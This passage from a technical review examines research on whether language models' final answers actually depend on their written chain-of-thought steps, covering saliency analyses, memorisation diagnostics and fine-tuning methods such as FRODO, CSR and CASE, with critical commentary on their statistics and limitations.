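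Their measure is a kind of saliency, an estimate of how strongly each earlier token affects a prediction. For a token t and an earlier token k, they compute in each layer

I(t ← k) = (1/H) · Σₕ | Aₕ(t,k) · ∂Lₜ/∂Aₕ(t,k) |.

Here Aₕ(t,k) is the attention that t pays to k in head h, H is the number of heads, and Lₜ is the negative log probability of the token the model wrote. The derivative estimates how much that probability would change if the attention changed slightly. An earlier token scores highly only if the model attends to it and changing that attention would affect the probability. Xu and colleagues scale the scores for each t to sum to 1, then average them over all pairs of tokens with one token from each of two reasoning steps.

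In the lower layers, correct solutions had noticeable saliency on the question and several earlier steps. Wrong solutions had most of their saliency on the current step and its immediate neighbours, and very little on the question. Xu and colleagues call this pattern in wrong solutions shallow lock-in. In the upper layers, the summary of a correct solution still drew on several thinking steps, while the summary of a wrong solution drew mostly on itself and the last few steps.

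So the wrong solutions depended less on both the question and the earlier steps. This doesn't fit a simple trade-off, in which a model that relied less on one would rely more on the other.

The measure has two weaknesses. It takes absolute values, so a number that pushed the model towards an error counts the same as a number that pushed it away from one. The scores for each token also add up to 1 over everything before it, so a longer chain leaves a smaller share for the question. If the wrong solutions were longer, some of the difference would appear even without any change in how the model reasons.

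The model could also go wrong first, and then stop using the question because nothing in it helps with the calculation it is now doing. Saliency in a finished wrong solution can't show which happened first.

### Forcing the model to look back

Xu and colleagues tested a remedy, and this test gives better evidence about cause than the saliency maps do. The first part of the remedy keeps attention to the question from falling below a set minimum, at most 15%, in the lowest quarter of the layers during the thinking. It takes any attention it adds from attention to the thinking itself. During the summary, it protects attention to the thinking in the same way. The second part adds a small average of the previous step's internal values to the first token of each new step in the top quarter of the layers.

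With both parts of the remedy, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 54.9% to 66.7% for the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 62.0% to 69.2% for GPT-OSS-20B. Over the 2024 and 2025 contests together, the remedy raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 63.8% to 70.6%, while letting the model write for longer with the same amount of computation raised it only to 65.0%. Replacing the step boundaries with random positions removed most of the gain on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in all three models tested, so the remedy does more than add a general disturbance.

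The part that protects attention to the question is the one relevant to shallow lock-in, and it had only a small effect on its own. It raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 62.0% to 64.5%, which is within the baseline's confidence interval of 58 to 66%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it is about as wide as 480 independent attempts would give, but these were 16 attempts at each of 30 problems, and attempts at the same problem are not independent.

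Xu and colleagues also sorted the errors that the remedy fixed by hand. They describe 38% as forgotten premises and 34% as intermediate results that the model failed to carry forward. In one example of a result not carried forward, the model correctly derived a term of +36 sin θ, dropped it when collecting terms, and answered 593. With the remedy, it kept the term and reached the correct answer, 540. How many solutions they sorted is unclear, because the total they give, 60, is the number of problems in the two contests.

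In another of the paper's examples, the repaired solution reaches a temperature ratio of 0.833 but then gives the option listed as 0.75, which the paper marks as correct. This may just be a misprint in the options, but the mismatch makes the example useless as evidence of a repair.

Some wrong solutions had normal saliency. On a geometry problem, the model considered only one orientation of a rhombus and reasoned consistently from that assumption, and the remedy did not help. Xu and colleagues call the causal link between the saliency patterns and the improvement suggestive, which seems right. Their results show that making a model rely more on earlier text can help, but not that relying on it too little caused most of the original errors.

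### Patterns memorised from training text

A model can also rely on the text just before a token without using what that text means. For example, after "96−", it might write whichever number most often followed those characters in its training text. Unlike copying, this shortcut can produce a number that appears nowhere in the problem.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, looked for such patterns in OLMo 2 13B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model whose pretraining text is open to search. They prompted it with worked examples and did not fine-tune it. For each token they took the model's 20 most probable candidates and counted how often each one followed the same preceding words in the pretraining text. The local score is the rank correlation between the two lists:

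local score = ρ( P(xᵢ | context), count(w xᵢ) ), for i = 1 to 20,

where w is the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the pretraining text together with the token the model wrote. A score near 1 means that the model ranks the candidates just as their frequencies would. Two further scores use how often a candidate appears alongside influential words from the question (long-range) or from the model's own earlier output (mid-range).

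In one example, the model had to count how many times a fruit appeared in a list and wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the pretraining text. The local score was 0.81, the mid-range score was 0.24, and the long-range score was 0.03.

The researchers sampled 200 wrong answers for each kind of problem. A separate model located the first wrong step, and GPT-4o picked out the wrong tokens in it. The researchers then attributed each wrong token to the source with the highest score. The altered problems had larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers, which cut the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.0% to 25.6%.

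| Model and problems | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, GSM8K | 67.3% | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| 13B, GSM8K with altered numbers | 47.4% | 29.9% | 22.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 57.1% | 24.2% | 18.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K with altered numbers | 42.3% | 31.7% | 26.0% |

The method assigns every wrong token a source, even when all three of its scores are low, so the 67% is not the share of errors that memorised local patterns caused. With only 20 candidates, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. In the smaller model, the highest of the three scores averaged 0.43 on ordinary GSM8K problems.

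The breakdown also covers only wrong tokens. If local patterns were also the top source for two thirds of correct tokens, the figure would not be specific to errors. There is some reason to suspect this, because on ordinary problems the correct steps had higher memorisation scores than the wrong ones. On altered problems the wrong steps scored higher, which fits Li and colleagues' view that familiar patterns help on familiar problems but mislead on unusual ones. Within a wrong GSM8K step, the highest-scoring token was wrong 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a randomly chosen token, so the scores help somewhat in locating errors.

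One of their problems shows why a correlation can't establish the cause. Rick killed 15 cougars last night. Today he killed three fewer cougars than that, and three times as many wolves as cougars. The correct answer is 12 cougars and 36 wolves today, but the model wrote 3×3=9 wolves. It may have followed a common pattern, since "3×3" is frequent in text about arithmetic, copied the 3 it had just written, or taken the wrong number from "three fewer" in the question. Changing "three fewer" to "five fewer" would separate the last explanation from the other two, because a model that took the wrong number from the question would now write 3×5, while a model following a common pattern or copying its own text would still write 3×3.

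Li and colleagues were right to study the first wrong step, since later steps may be wrong only because they build on it. Applying Xu and colleagues' saliency measure to that step and the one just before it would show whether models start to rely less on the question before they make an error.

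## Fine-tuning a model to depend on its written steps

Ordinary training rewards a correct answer whether the model took it from its steps or from the question. To make a model use its steps, researchers have to change what the training rewards, usually by altering a chain of steps and rewarding the model when its answer changes too.

### Direct and indirect effects

In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Debjit Paul and colleagues first measured which source existing models use when they turn a finished chain into an answer. They scored the direct effect of the question and its indirect effect through the chain as drops in accuracy. Let Acc(X, R) be the share of answers that solve the original problem when the model reads question X and chain R, with the subscript 0 for the original version and 1 for the edited one. Then

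indirect effect = Acc(X₀, R₀) − Acc(X₀, R₁),

direct effect = Acc(X₀, R₀) − Acc(X₁, R₀).

Suppose the edited pen problem has 13 boxes, so its chain is 13×8=104, 104−20=84, 84÷4=21. Given the old question with the new chain, a step-following model answers 21, which counts towards the indirect effect, while a question-following model still answers 19. Given the new question with the old chain, the step-following model answers 19 and the question-following model answers 21.

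The table gives the effects on GSM8K in percentage points, measured with chains written by GPT-4. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer.

| Model | Training | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | General pretraining | 27.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, solved examples in prompt | General pretraining | 45.6 | 0.9 |
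| Mistral-7B | General pretraining | 25.1 | 3.8 |
| Mixtral-8-7B | Listed only as a mixture of experts | 47.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | General pretraining | 57.2 | 5.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct-7B | Instruction tuning | 35.5 | 4.7 |
| Flan-T5-11B | Instructions and chains of thought | 31.2 | 12.2 |
| Flan-Alpaca-11B | Instructions and chains of thought | 25.0 | 7.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | RLHF | 1.4 | 36.7 |
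| Stable Vicuna-13B | RLHF | 45.1 | 2.4 |
| ChatGPT | RLHF | 57.8 | 16.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | RLHF and instruction tuning | 62.6 | 14.7 |

Paul and colleagues suggest that RLHF may discourage faithful reasoning, because ChatGPT and Llama-2-7B-Chat had larger direct effects than indirect effects. On GSM8K, this is true only of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They also suggest that training on chains of thought makes models more faithful, but the two Flan models scored about the same here as the small pretrained models.

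The fairest comparisons are between versions of the same model. Instruction tuning raised Mistral's indirect effect by about 10 points, while Llama-2-7B's fell to 1.4 in the chat version, whose answers barely depended on the chain. Solved examples in the prompt raised Llama-2-7B's indirect effect by 18 points without any training, so a low score may partly reflect difficulty with the task format. An indirect effect also can't exceed the model's accuracy with the intact chain, but this limit doesn't explain Llama-2-7B-Chat's low score, because its direct effect implies an accuracy of at least 36.7%.

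GPT-4, the twelfth model, read chains it had written itself. On GSM8K, its indirect effect was 21 points and its direct effect was 30, compared with 56 and 1 for ChatGPT in the same test. Paul and colleagues read the outputs and found that GPT-4 treated the altered steps as incorrect and continued with correct ones. The measure therefore counts error correction as a lack of reliance on the chain, so training a model to score high on it will discourage error correction.

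Their own training method, FRODO, uses two small models. The first writes the chain. It learns through DPO to prefer correct chains over irrelevant ones and over chains that lead to a different answer. The second reads the question x and a chain, and learns from three losses:

answer loss = −log P(y | x, r),

counterfactual loss = −log P(y′ | x, r′),

ranking loss = max(0, 1 − [h(x, r, y) − h(x, r′, y)]).

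Here r is a correct chain with answer y, r′ is a chain that leads to a different answer y′, and h is the logit of the answer. (The paper prints the ranking loss with the opposite sign, presumably by mistake, since that sign would reduce the indirect effect.) In the pen problem, the counterfactual loss would train the model to answer 21 to the original question after reading the chain for 13 boxes.

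Paul and colleagues trained FRODO on common-sense and science questions, not arithmetic. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with FRODO had an indirect effect of 39.9 points, compared with 32.2 for ordinary fine-tuning on chains. Its accuracy was 82.1%, compared with 65.1%.

### Penalising an answer that does not move

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, trained models on arithmetic as well as other tasks. Their method, Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR), works as follows:

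1. The model writes a chain r and an answer to the question x.
2. A small editor model alters the chain, for example by changing a minus to a plus, to produce r′.
3. A checking program confirms that r was valid and r′ is not.
4. The model predicts the answer again, this time after r′.
5. The loss penalises the model if the two predictions are too similar.

With y* as the correct answer, the loss is

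L = −log p(y* | x, r) − λ · KL( p(y | x, r) ‖ p(y | x, r′) ).

The first term rewards the correct answer after the original chain. The second, weighted by λ (usually 0.5), lowers the loss when the altered chain changes the prediction. If an example fails the check in step 3, only the first term applies. The editor learns to choose short edits that pass the check and strongly affect the prediction. In mathematics, 72% of its edits fall in the last 30% of the steps.

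The table shows results for Llama-2-13B on GSM8K. Sensitivity is the share of correctly answered problems in which an altered chain changes the answer.

| Training | Accuracy | Sensitivity | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.3% | 22.4% | 135 |
| Reward model that scores each step | 81.7% | 52.3% | 156 |
| CSR | 80.5% | 85.1% | 147 |

Training directly on verified steps gave 45.7%, and CSR with random edits instead of the editor's gave 61.2%. The version of CSR in the table was 0.8 percentage points less accurate than standard fine-tuning and used about 9% more computation. To save computation, it starts the extra loss partway through training and applies it only to the last operations. Without these two measures, training took 259 GPU-hours. Raising λ to 1 reduced accuracy to 76.8% and sensitivity to 78.9%.

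Some of the effect carried over to edits the model had not trained on. On GSM8K, sensitivity to altered comparisons was 71.4% with CSR, against 12.3% after standard fine-tuning. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, it rose only from 28.1% to 49.3%. On HotpotQA, 94.3% of answers survived a paraphrase, compared with 78.2% before, so CSR did not just make answers unstable. The exact figures need some caution because the paper is inconsistent. Akter and colleagues report gains of up to 70 points in their abstract, but the largest gain in their main results is 62.7, and they give the same method's sensitivity on HotpotQA as 84.6% in one table and 80.5% in another.

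A more basic problem is that the loss rewards any change in the prediction, even if the new answer isn't the one the altered chain implies. In one example, Jessie has 20 dollars and buys 4 packs of crayons for 2 dollars each. The altered chain ends with "20 + 8 = 12". The model with standard fine-tuning answered 12, and the CSR model answered 28.

Akter and colleagues conclude that the standard model ignored the last step, but it may have copied the 12 or noticed that the plus sign was wrong. The CSR model probably redid the sum, because 28 does not appear in the chain for it to copy. That is encouraging, but it is only one example. Jessie has 12 dollars left, so the CSR model gave the wrong answer despite its higher faithfulness score. An answer of 5 or 1,000 would also have counted as sensitive.

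### Hiding the question at the answer stage

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, define a faithful chain as one through which all of the question's influence on the answer passes. In symbols,

p(y | x, r) = p(y | r),

so once the chain is fixed, changing the question should not change the answer. Their method has a training stage and a change to how the model produces its answer. The training uses four sets of examples:

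| Set | Question | Chain | Target answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | Correct | Correct |
| Altered chain | Original | Leads to a wrong answer | That wrong answer |
| Misleading question | Adds that an MIT professor believes a wrong answer | Correct | Correct |
| Empty question | Removed | Correct | Correct |

In the last three sets, the loss covers only the answer, so the model does not learn to write wrong chains. These sets make the chain a better guide to the answer than the question is. Noisy steps did the opposite for Zhong's small transformers and led them to rely on the question.

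After training, the model can still attend to the question while it writes its chain. When it starts the answer, a mask sets the attention scores from answer tokens to question tokens to −∞, which makes the attention weights zero. For multiple-choice problems, the options stay visible. For true-or-false problems, the mask covers only 80% of the question, because the model has to identify which statement to judge.

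Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on science, common-sense and logic questions, but not on any arithmetic benchmark. They combined four measures into one faithfulness score. The first two were indirect and direct effects, now defined as the share of answers that change. The third was the share of answers that changed when dots replaced the chain, and the fourth cut the chain short to test how early the model reached its final answer. CASE had the highest combined score in all 12 pairings of model and dataset, on average 37% above the best competing method for each pairing. Its average accuracy, 74.9%, was about the same as that of the competing methods.

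The results for Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, show where the gain came from:

| Version | Accuracy | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Changed when dots replaced the chain | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.2% | 97.2% | 32.4% | 13.6% | 0.297 |
| Training only | 88.8% | 99.8% | 18.8% | 14.0% | 0.320 |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 97.8% | 2.8% | 56.0% | 0.630 |
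| Both | 86.8% | 98.4% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 0.650 |

Most of the improvement came from the mask. The original model already followed a counterfactual chain 97% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The large change came when dots replaced the chain. With the question masked and the chain gone, the model has almost no information for choosing among the options, so its answer will often change. This shows that the mask works, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to reason better from its steps.

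On StrategyQA, the direct effect rose from 38.2% to 48.0% in Llama and from 19.8% to 36.6% in Qwen3-8B. In the trained Llama, hiding more of the question raised it further, to 65.0% when the mask covered the whole question. If the answer depended only on the text of the chain, two answers to a true-or-false question after the same chain would differ at most half the time, even if the model guessed. The question must therefore have affected the answer other than through the chain's text.

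Information about the question probably reaches the answer through the hidden states at the chain's tokens, which the model computed while it could still attend to the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these states keep information about the question and count it as passing through the chain. A person reading the chain can't see this information, so the mask does not guarantee that the written text explains the answer.

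They also deleted the question and had the model answer from the chain's text alone. This lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 86.8% to 85.6%. The reported direct effect was 18.0%, although a deleted question can't influence the answer. The measure must therefore also pick up something else, perhaps random variation between answers, so its exact values are hard to interpret.

### When a model takes an edit for a mistake

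A model can also ignore an edited step because it treats the step as an error. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk et al., 2026) points out that an ordinary prompt includes no warning that someone may have changed the model's intermediate results on purpose. When an edited result conflicts with the question, the model may treat it as an inconsistency in the prompt.

They tested twelve instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters on tasks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure into the answer. The task closest to arithmetic was tracing a short Python program. In their example, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result, so for an input of 3, the trace has y = 4 and the answer is 8. They changed the trace to y = 7 and supplied it as a forced prefix. A model that follows its steps should then answer 14. Unlike CSR's sensitivity score, this test accepts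 only the answer that the edit implies.

Larger Qwen3 models tended to be more consistent with their own traces but did not follow edited ones more often. The 235-billion-parameter version's answer agreed with its own trace in 74% of cases, but with an edited trace in only 17%. Somov and colleagues suggest that strong models compute the result directly from the program.

If the models are only treating the edit as a mistake, telling them to trust it should make them more likely to follow it. Somov and colleagues tried two instructions. In one, they told the model that the structure might have been edited and took priority over the original context. In the other, they told it to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". They also fine-tuned two models with DPO on pairs of responses to edited structures, where the chosen response followed the edit and the rejected one kept the old answer.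 For the edited Python trace, the chosen answer would be 14 and the rejected answer 8.

The table shows how often each model's answers matched its structure both before and after the edit.

| Task and model | Ordinary prompt | First instruction | Second instruction | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python traces, Qwen3-8B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 37% |
| Python traces, Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 25% | 25% | 34% |
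| Chemistry grading, Qwen3-8B | 52% | 62% | 63% | 73% |
| Chemistry grading, Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 21% | 17% | 29% |
| Fact-checking, Qwen3-8B | 31% | 31% | 21% | 29% |
| Fact-checking, Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 28% | 35% | 29% |

The instructions had little effect on Python traces, so mistaking the edit for an error can't be the main reason these two models ignored it there. That mistake may matter more in fact-checking, where the stronger instruction raised Qwen3-32B from 50% to 76% and Llama-3.1-70B from 59% to 75%. DPO worked better than the instructions on Python traces and chemistry grading, but Qwen3-8B still met the standard on only 37% of the traces after DPO. Llama's result on traces varied by about 14 percentage points between training runs, mainly because it did not always use the required format, so its gain there is uncertain.

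The same training raised accuracy on unedited Python problems from 46% to 59% in Qwen and from 24% to 49% in Llama. But accuracy and sensitivity to the written steps can evidently change separately. In fact-checking, Qwen's accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but it followed edits no more reliably. After preference tuning, Olmo-3 became more sensitive to its steps but no more accurate.

### What happens to error correction

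A model that depends on its steps will also carry their errors into the answer. Wang and colleagues' results include indirect evidence of this, which they present only as a gain in faithfulness. In one test, they kept the question and replaced the model's chain with one written to support a different answer. The table shows how often each model kept its original answer on StrategyQA before and after CASE training, without the mask.

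| Model | Kept its answer, before | Kept its answer, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.8% | 0.8% | 60.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2% | 12.6% | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26.6% | 4.4% | 60.8% | 64.0% |

Training made all three models more accurate on ordinary questions but much less likely to keep their original answers when given an opposing chain. Some of the opposing chains may have been right, because the models' original answers were often wrong. But a model that keeps its answer less than 1% of the time will accept almost every wrong chain, even those with obvious errors.

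Ordinary accuracy can hide this loss. Let e be the share of problems on which the model writes a wrong chain, and c the share of those on which it still answers correctly. If correct chains always lead to correct answers,

accuracy = (1 − e) + e·c.

If training removes all recovery from wrong chains, c becomes zero and accuracy falls by e·c. In the models that Phan and colleagues studied, e·c was at most 1.9% on GSM8K, because the models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. If Llama-2-13B is similar, the 0.8-point drop with CSR could mean that the model lost some or nearly all of its ability to recover from errors. The estimates also vary by 0.6 to 0.8 points between training runs, so the drop could be partly noise.

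CSR might preserve some of the model's ability to recover from errors. When the model's own chain is already invalid, CSR skips the KL term but still rewards the correct answer. This trains the model to reach the right answer after a wrong chain, while the KL term penalises it for doing the same after a planted error. Akter and colleagues estimate that 8 to 12% of training examples started from an incoherent chain, so both kinds of example were common enough to matter. They did not test which had the larger effect on how the model handles its own errors.

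None of the four papers measured whether training changed how often a model recovers from its own wrong steps. Paul and colleagues noticed GPT-4 correcting altered steps but did not count the corrections. Somov and colleagues tested corrections, but they supplied the right structure themselves after the model had written a wrong one. Models generally followed these corrections less often than they followed planted errors. This may be partly due to difficulty, because the corrections were for problems the models had got wrong and the planted errors were for problems they had got right.

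The training formats also give the model little opportunity to respond well to an error. In CSR and CASE, the model reads a finished chain and has to answer immediately, so it can follow the error or bypass it, but it can't write "12×8 is 96, not 100". To allow explicit corrections, the training would have to let the model continue writing after the altered step, reward it for stating a correction, and penalise it only for silently returning to the old answer.

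### Reading the question correctly

Making the final answer depend on the written steps also doesn't make those steps correct. Suppose a model misreads the pen problem and writes 96−28=68 and 68÷4=17. If it follows these steps perfectly, it answers 17. With the question masked, it can't use the original text to correct the 28 to 20, the number of pens Mia gave away.

Xu and colleagues' remedy protects the model's attention to the question while it writes its steps. CASE changes only the later answer stage, so the two methods could in principle work together.

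FRODO comes closest to training this ability, because its first model learns specifically to write better chains. Paul and colleagues read 100 of these chains and judged 77% relevant on one dataset and 59% on another, compared with 74% and 54% after ordinary fine-tuning. With so few chains, these differences could easily be due to chance. A relevant chain can also still contain a misread number.

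Akter and colleagues report accuracy on GSM8K, which would fall if CSR made the model misread many questions, but not how often the model's steps use the right numbers. A direct test would be to make edit (b) to the pen problem and compare how often the CSR model and the model with standard fine-tuning write 96−28=68.
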